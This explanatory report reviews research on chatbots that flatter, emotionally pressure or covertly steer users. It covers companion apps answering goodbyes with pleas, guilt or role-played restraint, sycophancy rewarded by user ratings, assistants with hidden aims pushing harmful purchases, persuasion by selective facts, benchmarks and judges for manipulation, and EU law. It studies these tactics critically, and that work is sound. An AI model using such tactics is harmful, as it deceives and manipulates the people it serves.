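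Leaving the ratings out of training would not have been enough, because OpenAI also used people's reactions to decide whether to launch. Choosing the chatbot version users like best is much like choosing the highest-scoring of 14 drafts, so it can favour flattery even if training doesn't.

### Subscriptions, time and advertising

Mara pays a flat subscription, so the company behind her chatbot earns nothing extra when she chats for longer, and it has to pay for the computing power each reply uses. If she leaves, it loses 15 euros a month. The subscription therefore gives the company a reason to make her attached and to pressure her when she tries to cancel. Goutbeek argues that attachment can keep people with a chatbot, just as their friends keep them on a social network. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a newer model, users who had grown fond of the old one protested, and OpenAI brought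 it back within days.

In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would introduce advertisements in the free version of ChatGPT. Advertisers pay for people's attention and for information about them, so a long conversation about someone's marriage can become valuable to the company even if she never buys a subscription. Goutbeek quotes a former OpenAI researcher who warned on resigning that advertising built on what users confide could manipulate people in ways "we do not have the tools to understand, let alone prevent".

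OpenAI has promised to label advertisements clearly and keep them separate from the chatbot's replies. That would avoid undisclosed promotion inside intimate conversations, a practice Figueroa (2026) wants to prohibit in *The Limits of Artificial Companionship*. If Mara wrote that she couldn't sleep and her chatbot recommended a brand of mattress, she would probably take this as advice from a confidant. Figueroa accepts that each user's loss may look trivial, but argues that across millions of conversations the practice would corrupt the medium. A labelled advertisement next to the reply doesn't deceive her in this way, though it still gives the company a reason to keep her talking.

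Companion services hold people's attention for a long time. Goutbeek reports that the average Character.AI user spends 93 minutes a day in conversation, nearly eight times as long as the average ChatGPT session. This probably exaggerates the difference, because it compares a whole day's use with a single session.

### Have companies acted on these incentives?

Goutbeek's case rests largely on the history of social media, including Facebook's early promises of user control, which eroded as its commercial incentives grew. That history is a good reason to watch what OpenAI does with advertising, but it doesn't show that OpenAI has made ChatGPT more emotional in order to sell advertisements.

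The evidence about training and testing is better. OpenAI rewarded its model for users' approval and launched the update despite its testers' doubts. It says that when it tries out a new model on a small group, it looks at usage patterns as well as ratings. But its account doesn't show that it was trying to keep people talking for longer.

The sycophancy that Cheng and colleagues measured is also weak evidence of a profit motive. Seven of their 11 models were open-weight, so anyone can download and run them without paying the developer for each conversation. Similar training methods are a more likely common cause than developers' wish to protect subscriptions.

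OpenAI says its rewards take into account whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with its published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. Ibrahim and colleagues note that OpenAI also trains its models to be "empathetic" and "engaging", and that Anthropic wants Claude to have a "warm relationship" with users. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily. This is a better target than a thumbs-up, but someone can be satisfied for years with a chatbot that always takes her side. OpenAI has not said how much each reward counts, which an outsider would need to know to judge these aims.

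### What pushes the other way

A company can also lose customers through manipulation, for example if its companion app annoys people by pleading with them when they say goodbye. Flattery can annoy people too, and some users in the Imagining the Digital Future Center's survey thought that AI agreed with them too much.

Developers also train and test against sycophancy. After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch checks and block a launch over a model's personality even if users liked the model. Shapira and colleagues propose reducing the reward for agreement by just enough to stop training from making it more common. In Mara's case, taking 0.3 off the plea's score would keep the plea at 5%. But the correction works only if the developer can recognise pleas, and a model can replace an obvious trick with a subtler one, as the booking chatbot did. Ibrahim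 and colleagues suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists, though nobody yet knows whether this would preserve both warmth and honesty.

Customers can punish only the influence they notice. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people often described the flattering chatbot as objective, fair or honest. Mara may well cancel over a clumsy plea, but she has no reason to leave a chatbot that agrees with her if she thinks its opinions are honest.

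## Emotional pressure and dependence in companion chatbots

An emotional plea from a chatbot may annoy some users and keep others talking, and De Freitas, Oguz-Uguralp and Kaan-Uguralp measured both effects in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*. They studied the moment when users say goodbye, because users have then made it clear that they want to leave. In their preliminary look at three companion apps, nearly a quarter of users said goodbye before leaving.

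### How companion apps respond to a goodbye

The researchers tested five companion apps (Replika, Character.AI, Chai, Talkie and PolyBuzz) and Flourish, an app designed for wellbeing. They had 200 short conversations on each, using simulated users, and started afresh every time. After four exchanges they sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now" and saved the reply. Two of them then sorted the replies by hand and agreed almost every time. They found six manipulative tactics:

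| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
| Emotional neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% |
| Pressure to respond | "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 20% |
| Fear of missing out | "Before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 16% |
| Restraint | The character grabs the user's arm: "No, you're not going." | 13% |
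| Ignoring the goodbye | The chatbot carries on as if the user had not said it | 3% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic. Mara's lonely message would count as emotional neglect.

PolyBuzz used at least one tactic in 59% of its replies, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.AI in 26.5%, Chai in 13.5% and Flourish in none. The study's headline figure of 37% is the average for the five companion apps. Including Flourish would lower it to 31%. An apparently earlier version of the paper gave 43%, and in the abstract of an April 2026 talk, De Freitas (2026) says only "over one-third". The study does not appear to be in a journal yet, so these numbers could still change.

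Flourish's clean record suggests that a chatbot can be supportive without pleading, but the audit can't explain why the other apps differ. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers picked popular characters at random. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that users create most of the characters on Character.AI, so when a possessive vampire grabs someone's arm, the chatbot may be playing the role it was given. The researchers judged the replies only by their wording.

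The percentages also describe the apps as they were in spring 2025 or earlier, and companies often change their models. Every conversation was new and brief, so the audit did not test how an app responds to someone who has confided in it for a year.

### What kept people talking

To test whether the tactics work, the researchers ran experiments with more than 3,300 American adults. In one experiment, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion built on OpenAI's GPT-4. The software then told them to choose and send a farewell message. Jessie answered with either a friendly goodbye or one of five tactics from the audit, and participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

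All five tactics kept people longer than the friendly goodbye did. The last column of this table comes from a separate experiment, in which other participants read the replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app:

| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Seconds stayed | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Premature exit | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
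| Emotional neglect | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |
| Pressure to respond | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Fear of missing out | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Restraint | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |

De Freitas and colleagues report that the tactics increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. The largest increase came from the hook "I want to say one more thing", which raised the average number of messages from 0.23 after a friendly goodbye to 3.60. The ratio is so large because most people who got the friendly goodbye wrote nothing more. In absolute terms, people who got the hook sent on average three or four more messages of about five words each and stayed less than a minute and a half longer.

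In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hook raised average curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale but left expected enjoyment at about 57, so people did not stay because they expected to enjoy it. In the first experiment, anger also helped explain why people wrote more after the pushier replies, though it did not make them stay longer. Angry users seem to have sent a quick retort and left. One person answered the chatbot's plea of neglect with "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol".

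This explanation is less certain than the effect. The researchers assigned the replies at random, so the replies clearly caused people to stay. But they asked about feelings only after the conversation had ended, and someone who has just spent two minutes trying to learn a secret may infer from this that she was curious.

The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued after a tactic. People replied politely in 43% of them, often softening their exit to avoid offending the chatbot, and the share rose to 54% after the plea of neglect. One participant, whose chatbot had said it feared being left alone again, kept reassuring it and told it to take care of itself. Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, compares such reactions to the Tamagotchi, a 1996 toy containing a digital creature that died if its owner neglected it. Children and adults looked after it even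 though they knew it wasn't alive.

Guilt, which the lonely message to Mara relies on, did not explain any of the effects. The researchers had expected this, because people usually feel guilty towards someone they are close to, and 15 minutes is too short to become close. They found no difference between 5-minute and 15-minute conversations, but that comparison tested only the hook, which works through curiosity. These experiments don't show whether "I'll be so lonely without you" becomes more powerful after a year of nightly conversations.

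### Why the subtle tactics cost a company less

A company benefits most from a tactic that keeps people in the app without making them want to leave it for good. The final experiment asked 1,137 people to imagine using a companion app and showed each of them one of the replies. Those who saw the plea of neglect or the grabbed arm were much more inclined to quit the app and warn others about it than those who saw a neutral goodbye, and more of them thought the company deserved to be sued. The hook did not differ significantly from the neutral goodbye on any of these measures.

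So the plea of neglect gains the company less than one extra message and may lose it a subscriber, while the hook gains several messages with no measurable downside. A company that tested both would choose the hook if it counted only time in the app, and probably even if it also counted cancellations. Training that rewards engagement could produce the same behavior without anyone choosing it.

De Freitas told Karpas that people are "not very good at detecting" manipulation by fear of missing out. His own participants did a little better than that. On average, they rated the hook as more manipulative than the neutral reply, though they didn't hold it against the company. According to De Freitas, seeing manipulative intent also weakens the pull of curiosity, so exposing the trick should make it less effective.

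The harm to the company is less certain than the gains, because participants only said what they would do about an imaginary app. Real users who are fond of their companion might forgive a plea that people new to it find creepy. The experiments also all concerned the end of a conversation, whereas Mara wants to end her subscription. A trick that delays someone for 80 seconds will not necessarily make her pay for another month.

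### A catalogue of dark patterns

The farewell tactics belong to a larger family of dark patterns, interface designs that steer users into choices they would not otherwise make. Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026), in *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, a report for the Center for Democracy and Technology in Washington, went through the patterns that researchers had described in websites, games and other technologies. They kept 37 that could apply to chatbots and sorted them into five categories:

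- Data and memory exploitation, such as promising that a secret is safe when the company has access to it.
- Informationally misleading design, such as Replika's description of itself as "a companion that truly cares".
- User autonomy compromised for engagement, such as rewards for logging in every day.
- False social and emotional connection, such as making a user feel guilty for leaving.
- Incentivised and coercive monetisation, such as sending a user blurred "romantic selfies" that he could not view without paying.

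False connection is the category that deals with emotion. It covers cute or sexualised avatars, "playacting" (pretending to have feelings, memories or experiences), sycophancy, appeals to guilt or shame, emotional appeals tailored to the user's history, and approaching people when they are vulnerable. The message to Mara about loneliness combines playacting with an appeal to guilt. If the system chose it because of her notes, it is also a tailored appeal.

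Emotion also plays a part in other categories. The blurred selfies work only on someone who feels attracted to the character, and "truly cares" is a claim about feelings. But the tactic that worked best in the farewell experiments is not especially emotional. It resembles the teasers ChatGPT sometimes puts at the end of a reply, such as "If you want, I'll tell you what it is", which Joshi and colleagues list under engagement. Removing every display of sadness from a chatbot could therefore leave the most effective tactic in place.

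The catalogue describes what chatbots could do, but its method cannot establish how often they do it. Joshi and colleagues found no evidence that companies pick out users at vulnerable moments, and they had not seen a chatbot company demand payment to prevent a loss, for example by threatening to delete someone's saved memories. The catalogue is also very broad. It includes hallucinations, the false statements that language models sometimes produce, even though an invented date, for example, usually doesn't steer the user toward anything in particular.

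Their distinction between patterns that are harmful by themselves and patterns that users may want is more useful. They think companies should never play on users' emotions to influence their decisions, target them when they are vulnerable, or sneak purchases past them, but that playacting can be welcome if the user chooses it. They recommend that companies avoid mentioning the user's bond with the chatbot when promoting a renewal or an upgrade. That would rule out the lonely message on Mara's cancellation page but still allow the chatbot to point out that she sleeps better.

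### Loneliness and dependence over several weeks

When a companion chatbot manipulates a user who is trying to say goodbye, she loses a minute or so. Dependence could harm her much more if she comes to feel she cannot cope without the chatbot or gives up other company for it. Yet many people use companion chatbots because they are already lonely, and the chatbots may help with that loneliness.

Karpas reports that De Freitas began studying goodbyes after finding that companion chatbots made people less lonely. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), he and other colleagues found that talking to a companion chatbot relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. Over a week of daily conversations, people also felt less lonely after each one, largely because they felt heard. Kim and colleagues (2025) found that loneliness fell among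 176 South Korean students after two weeks with a social chatbot, but the study had no comparison group, so it might have fallen anyway.

Longer trials are less encouraging. In 2025 Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 adults to use ChatGPT daily for four weeks under one of nine conditions. These combined three modes (text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice) with three kinds of topic (personal, impersonal or freely chosen). The conditions had small, mixed effects. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own, but somewhat less dependent on the chatbot. Voice at first seemed better than text on both measures, but this advantage faded among heavy users.

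The trial is better known for finding that participants who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end, and socialised less. Those who trusted the chatbot more were also more dependent, and those who tended to become emotionally attached were lonelier. But the researchers did not assign anyone to heavy use, so lonely people may have talked to it more. Joshi and colleagues cite the trial as showing that extensive interaction can increase loneliness, which this comparison doesn't establish. Since everyone used ChatGPT, the trial also can't show whether participants would have been better off without it.

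Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano (2025) had 183 people either talk to a companion chatbot or play word games for ten minutes a day over three weeks. The two groups did not differ significantly in their social health or relationships. However, a trial of this size could miss a small effect, and many devoted users spend far more than ten minutes a day. People who saw the chatbot as more human reported that it influenced their relationships more, but this is a correlation.

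The strongest evidence that a chatbot's design can cause attachment comes from Kirk and colleagues (2025), whose trials included 3,532 people. They adjusted a language model's inner workings to vary how strongly it sought a relationship with the user, and randomly assigned people to the different versions. Over four weeks, people enjoyed the relationship-seeking versions less but became more attached and more interested in having an AI companion in future. Attachment was strongest with a moderately relationship-seeking model, so a chatbot that expresses love in every message may create less attachment than a slightly more reserved one. A month of use had no detectable benefit for people's psychological or social health.

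These results are compatible with the earlier ones, because a conversation can relieve loneliness for an evening without making someone less lonely a month later. The British trial of personal advice found no lasting benefit either. *Tool or Companion?* (Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira, 2026) also describes short-term relief alongside reports of emotional dependence, worsening symptoms and self-harm. Such reports are a reason to look for serious harm among a small group of users, which a trial could easily miss because most of the people it averages over are doing fine.

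### The Character.AI lawsuits

The most serious allegations concern children. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google over the suicide of her son Sewell Setzer III, who was 14. She alleged that his long, intimate conversations with the company's chatbots had led to his death. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* describes several other lawsuits by families who claim that their teenagers killed or harmed themselves after using the platform.

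Harrison Dupré reports that Garcia's lawsuit ended in a settlement, so it produced no judgment on what caused her son's death. Companies settle for many reasons, including to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial. The cause would be hard to establish even with every message available, because a teenager in despair may turn to a chatbot, which may then worsen the despair, ease it or do neither. The cases are good evidence that some children had intense relationships with these products, but they don't show how many suicides, if any, the products caused.

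Character.AI filed for bankruptcy protection in October 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), it blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and warned that it would close the platform without a suitable offer. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), published on 2 December, named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition as the winning bidder, at more than 32 million dollars in cash and other consideration. The company says that safety has remained a priority and that the new owner is committed to the same standards. According to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026), the deal includes 21 million user accounts, and state regulators are objecting before a court hearing this month.

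### Impaired choice or heavy use

People can use a chatbot heavily and still be in control of their lives. The long hours people spend on Character.AI are not enough to show a loss of autonomy, since many people spend as long on chess or television and would defend doing so. To show that a chatbot impairs someone's choice, a study has to find that it moves them away from what they want on reflection, by some means other than giving them a good reason. The correlation between heavy use and loneliness in the MIT and OpenAI trial does not meet this standard. Even if chatting did make people lonelier, people sometimes knowingly choose things that are bad for them.

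The farewell experiments come closer to showing that chatbots can keep people talking against their wishes. People stayed although they did not expect to enjoy it more, and in the conversations the researchers read, three quarters of them repeated that they were leaving. But the software had told them when to say goodbye, so they may not have wanted to leave. Staying out of curiosity is also not always a bad choice, since a friend who says "one more thing" at the door may have something important to say. A chatbot that does the same is playing a trick if it has nothing to add, but the experiments did not examine whether the rest of the conversation was worth staying for.

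In the trials by Kirk and colleagues, participants wanted the chatbot more while liking it less. This is a more worrying sign because the same gap appears in addiction, but it also appears in ordinary attachments. People keep visiting an old friend whose stories no longer excite them, and they don't think they have lost control. The trials measured an intention to seek more companionship, which is different from trying to cut down and failing.

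A better study would ask users each Sunday how much time they plan to spend with their companion that week, randomly assign half of them a version that sends pleading or teasing messages when they leave, and compare their actual use with their plans. A month later, researchers could ask who regretted the difference. If a participant had planned to have dinner with her sister on Thursday but stayed home to comfort the chatbot, that would be evidence of impaired choice, even if she used the app for only 20 minutes that week.

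## Experiments on how chatbots change beliefs and decisions

A chatbot can change someone's mind about a tax or an investment without expressing any feeling. To measure such changes, researchers usually ask people for an opinion or a choice, let them talk to a chatbot that has been given an aim, and ask again. The difference shows how far people moved, but whether the chatbot respected their autonomy also depends on how it moved them, for example with good reasons, false claims or pressure.

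### Arguing about politics

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, later published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 UK adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked for about nine minutes to a model instructed to change their view, and rated the statement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

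A March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted people's views by 11.8 points on average, more than GPT-4.5 or Grok-3 did. That is enough to take someone from 40 to about 52, just past the midpoint. Talking to GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. At least 36% of a conversation's effect remained a month later.

The researchers then compared several ways of making a model more persuasive:

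| Change | Extra persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Sending the most persuasive of 12 or more drafts (open models) | 2.3 |
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Giving the model information about the participant | 0.4 |

Researchers used a reward model to select the draft reply that it predicted would change a person's mind most. This raised a small open model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. People can therefore build a persuasive chatbot without a large company's resources.

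Facts were more persuasive than psychological techniques such as storytelling or appealing to people's moral values. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. A fact-checking model, whose ratings agreed well with those of professionals, rated 81% of all claims as accurate. When the March version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, and the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%.

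Making false claims does not seem to have made the chatbots more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but persuaded no better. The models may have made errors simply because they made so many claims. If so, better models could avoid these errors, and there is some sign that they can. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a newer chatbot made almost three times as many claims per message, and 95.7% passed the accuracy threshold.

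### Arguments tailored to the person

Personal information has a surprisingly small effect on how persuasive chatbots are, given that many people fear chatbots will find the one argument that works on each of us. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) at first seemed to contradict this finding. In the study, 900 people debated online for about ten minutes against either GPT-4 or another person. Some opponents received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

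With this personal information, GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human opponent in 64.4% of the comparisons that were not ties. Without it, GPT-4 did not differ detectably from a human. The original article also stated that GPT-4 did significantly better with the information than without it, but this was based on a calculation error. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues' *Author Correction* (2026) reports that the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.07). The experiment still shows that GPT-4 with personal information could be more persuasive than ordinary people, but it does not show that the information made GPT-4 more persuasive.

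Newer systems may not need personal information to be persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with elite debaters, including four world champions. We can't infer much about Mara's chatbot from either study, though, because its notes on her contain far more than her age and education.

### Persuading with selected truths

Chatbots can talk people out of conspiracy theories, and *Just the Facts* (2026) tested why. The effect clearly weakened only when the chatbot had to argue without evidence or reasoned counterarguments. Replies half as long, with about a third fewer claims, worked about as well. This complicates the finding about political arguments, because it suggests that the presence of evidence may matter more than the amount.

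Evidence can also lead people towards a conspiracy theory. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) told a chatbot to increase people's belief in a conspiracy theory. Requiring the chatbot to be truthful made it less effective. In some conversations it argued against the theory instead, and belief fell by about 14 points. But in others it raised belief by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context, a practice known as paltering.

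Mara's company could do the same. The claim "Most people who have used the app for six months sleep well" might be true only because those who slept badly had already left, so Mara could check the figure and still draw the wrong conclusion.

People may also become more confident without becoming better informed. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), an assistant argued for particular answers to factual questions, and some of those answers were false. The conversations averaged little more than a minute. On the questions participants had been least sure about, their confidence rose from 21% to 76%, while their accuracy went from 50% to 47%.

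### From opinions to actions

Because people can change their opinions without acting on them, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, gave participants the chance to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. The experiments included 14,779 UK adults and used models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other, compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

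Presenting facts was among the best ways to change opinions but the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a mixture of techniques that included emotional appeals, small initial commitments and thoughts of future regret. The versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most did not reliably get the most signatures. But one experiment had only 15 versions and the other only eight, so a moderate relationship could have gone undetected.

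The chatbots changed opinions mainly among people who did not support the petition, and got signatures mainly from people who already supported it. Getting supporters to sign can be harmless, because one of the best strategies was to help people plan when and how they would act, which can serve their own goals. If Mara's chatbot did this on the evening she wants to cancel, it would help her find the cancellation link.

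Shopping gives companies a more direct reason to influence decisions. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), about 22% of people chose a sponsored product from a search page, and about 27% did when a chatbot listed sponsored products first. When the chatbot promoted them, 55.5% chose one, even though the products were labeled "Sponsored" and the researchers had warned people about promotion. Telling the chatbot to hide its intent reduced the figure to 40.7%, which was still well above the roughly 27% for placement alone.

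### Assistants with hidden aims

In the political experiments, the chatbot usually argued openly for a position. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied assistants that pretended to be neutral. The researchers gave 233 people imaginary problems, such as choosing a fitness tracker or dealing with criticism at work. Each problem had one good solution and three harmful ones. One harmful purchase was a product with a low initial price but a subscription that would eventually exceed the buyer's budget.

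Participants rated the options before and after talking with one of three assistants, all built on GPT-4o. The first was neutral and tried to help. The second had hidden instructions that awarded it 100 points for steering the participant to a particular harmful option. The third had the same hidden aim and a list of psychological tactics.

| Switched to a harmful option | Neutral | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
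|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Emotional problems | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |

The abstract gives slightly different figures for purchases (35.8% with the neutral assistant and 62.3% with the one that had a hidden aim), but the gap is large in both sets of figures. At least three quarters of participants in every group found their assistant helpful, so a user's satisfaction is poor evidence that the assistant isn't steering her.

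Sabour and colleagues conclude that a chatbot with a hidden aim can sway people's decisions without sophisticated tactics. Their evidence is weaker than it looks, because even the assistant without the list of tactics had the participant's personality profile and instructions to consider their vulnerabilities. The participants' own money and friendships were also not at stake, and people may be more careful when they are.

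*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), from Google DeepMind, distinguishes how often a model tries to manipulate people from how often it succeeds. Its nine experiments involved 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. Some then read cards with one-sided arguments, while others talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal. In half of these conversations the model was told to use manipulative tactics, and in the rest it was told not to deceive anyone.

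Of the people who had initially leaned the other way, these shares changed sides, calculated from the study's counts:

| Topic | Cards | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investments | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

In the policy conversations, an automated judge found a manipulative tactic in 30.3% of replies when Gemini was instructed to use such tactics and in 8.8% when it was not. The share of people who changed sides was only about three percentage points higher with the instructions, a difference that could be due to chance. Appeals to guilt and fear were associated with less change. They may have backfired, or Gemini may have used them mainly on people who were already resisting.

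The effect on actions was smaller. About 60% of those who discussed investments with Gemini staked part of a small bonus on their choice, compared with 52% of those who read cards. For supplements, the conversations had no detectable effect on what people did. The comparison with cards also cannot separate manipulation from ordinary persuasion, since an honest conversation might also have been more convincing than cards. Including a group that talked to an open advocate would have helped distinguish the two.

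In PUPPET, an experiment by Shen and colleagues on everyday questions, some of the chatbot's hidden goals were harmful, such as making the user dependent or collecting her data, and others were meant to benefit her. A chatbot with a harmful goal might answer someone who felt alone by offering to be "the one place you come to". Beliefs moved by about 16 points on average, ignoring direction, but the median change was close to zero. People moved in both directions, so much of the movement cannot have been successful steering. Participants also rated their beliefs immediately after the conversation, so some of the changes may not have lasted.

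### What happens in ordinary use

Unlike paid participants, who have to keep talking, ordinary users can change the subject. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a general assistant and recruited 3,160 Americans to use it. For eight weeks, some used a version instructed to argue subtly against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the topic came up naturally. Others used an ordinary version and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

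The single open conversation moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, and the eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved them by 0.034. If the proposal had been on a ballot, the open conversation would have changed the result by about 21 percentage points. The hidden persuasion would have changed it by about 1 point, which was not statistically significant. The models were capable of stronger persuasion, since in a separate test a single persuasive conversation with DeepSeek V3.2 moved people by 0.56 standard deviations and one with Claude Sonnet 5 moved them by 0.82.

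The hidden version had few chances to persuade. Four in ten participants never encountered the topic, even after the researchers added features that encouraged conversations about the economy. Those who did usually got a brief remark, which seems to have had little effect. Users of the hidden version were slightly more likely to find the assistant biased and less willing to keep using it.

This is more reassuring about politics than about subscriptions. Mara raises the topic herself when she writes that she may cancel, so the company doesn't have to wait for a suitable one. The company also needs to change only one decision, and the farewell experiments showed that even a brief message can delay people.

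### Testing models without human participants

Experiments with thousands of people are slow and expensive, so developers also use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions that they can put to any model. In *DarkBench*, Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) defined six kinds of dark pattern, including sycophancy and attempts to keep the user talking. They wrote prompts designed to provoke each kind and had language models produce more, for a total of 660. They then collected replies from 14 models.

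Another language model reads a description of the dark pattern and the conversation, then labels whether the pattern is present. Each tested model's score is the share of its replies flagged as containing the pattern. These scores make models easy to compare, but because each is based on single replies, they don't measure pressure that builds up over a long conversation.

Newer benchmarks therefore use longer conversations, often with a language model playing the user. *CogManip* (2026) reviews several and finds they still cover too few tactics. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) adds that testing one kind of behaviour in one setting can miss the most important sign of manipulation. A chatbot that behaves well when selling a phone may still plead with a user who wants to end the conversation.

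DarkBench's scores are also out of date, since its 14 models are all older than the leading models of 2026. Akbulut and colleagues give more recent figures for Gemini 3 Pro. In conversations with simulated users, their judge flagged 64.5% of replies when the model was told to manipulate, 22.3% when it was given only a persuasive goal, and 1.9% when it was asked to help the person decide. The first two figures are more than double those for real people, so simulated users are not a reliable substitute. The low rate for ordinary help suggests that a company's instructions to the model matter a great deal.

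### Why a judge may mistake warmth for manipulation

Whether a warm sentence is manipulative often depends on facts outside the text that an automated judge reads. "I'm here for you, and you don't have to decide tonight" could comfort a bereaved user or keep a subscriber from cancelling before the next payment. To tell the difference, the judge would need information about what the company wanted, what the user had asked for and whether the statement was true.

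The DeepMind judge was correct on about 95% of clear examples, but it agreed with human raters on only 57% of difficult ones. Experts and ordinary people also disagreed with each other on the difficult examples. The test did not examine warmth separately, so it does not show how many friendly replies the judge would wrongly flag.

When manipulation is rare, even a judge that makes few mistakes can flag more harmless replies than manipulative ones. Suppose 1 in 100 of a chatbot's replies is manipulative, and a judge catches 94% of these but also flags 2% of the harmless ones. Out of 10,000 replies, it would correctly flag 94 and wrongly flag 198. A company that trained its chatbot to avoid such flags might make it colder without making it much more honest.

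A judge can also miss manipulation that sounds kind. When Sabour and colleagues gave their assistant a list of tactics, it relied on making people feel good in 45.8% of its replies about emotional problems and on guilt in only 5.1%. Researchers could test a judge by showing it the same friendly replies under two system prompts, one that asks for comfort and one that asks the chatbot to prevent cancellations. If the verdict never changes with the prompt, the judge is assessing only the tone.

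Even judging the tactics correctly would not show how much they affected people, so a message's effect has to be measured by testing it on people. In the PUPPET data, the best existing score, a general rating of persuasiveness, correlated at only 0.14 with the size of belief change. Language models' direct predictions of the change correlated better, at 0.38 to 0.46, but were still wrong by 14 to 17 points on average.

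### When there are too many facts to check

Much of the persuasion in these experiments looks rational, because the chatbot makes claims about the world that the user can in principle assess. Such claims are very different from emotional appeals like "I'll be so lonely without you", and a chatbot isn't manipulative just because its arguments succeed.

But people can check only some of what a chatbot tells them. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combinations of model and instructions in their 2025 experiments made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, of which nearly 30% were inaccurate. That is six or seven inaccurate claims, and the user doesn't know which ones. If each claim took two minutes to check, she would need about 44 minutes to check everything she was told in a nine-minute conversation. Most people will trust the chatbot instead, which means they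 follow it as an authority even though it seems to be offering them reasons.

Patients trust doctors in much the same way, and often rightly. A good doctor tries to choose the facts that matter to the patient, including those that count against the treatment. A model trained to change minds selects facts for their effect, so the user may get a misleading picture even if every claim is true. The user is still reasoning, but from facts selected to produce a particular conclusion.

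This explanation has limits, because facts did not make the difference in the petition experiments, and deciding to keep a subscription may be more like signing a petition than forming an opinion on tax. An honest adviser, at least, loses little by saying less, since replies half as long worked about as well in the conspiracy experiments. Mara's chatbot could give her its two best reasons for staying and the best reason for leaving, and she would have time to check all three.

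## The European Union's rules on manipulative chatbots

The European Union's AI Act (2024) bans manipulative AI only when it causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. EU consumer law requires much less harm but covers only commercial dealings. A chatbot therefore does not break EU law merely by changing someone's mind with a misleading selection of facts. In autumn 2026 the European Commission proposed two further sets of rules, neither of which is law yet. All of these rules are aimed at companies, unlike the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds states.

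### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025. It bans an AI system if five things are true:

1. The system uses a subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive technique.
2. The technique has the objective or the effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour.
3. It does this by appreciably impairing the person's ability to make an informed decision.
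4. The person therefore takes a decision that she would not otherwise have taken.
5. The result causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to her, to someone else or to a group.

A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to 35 million euros or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

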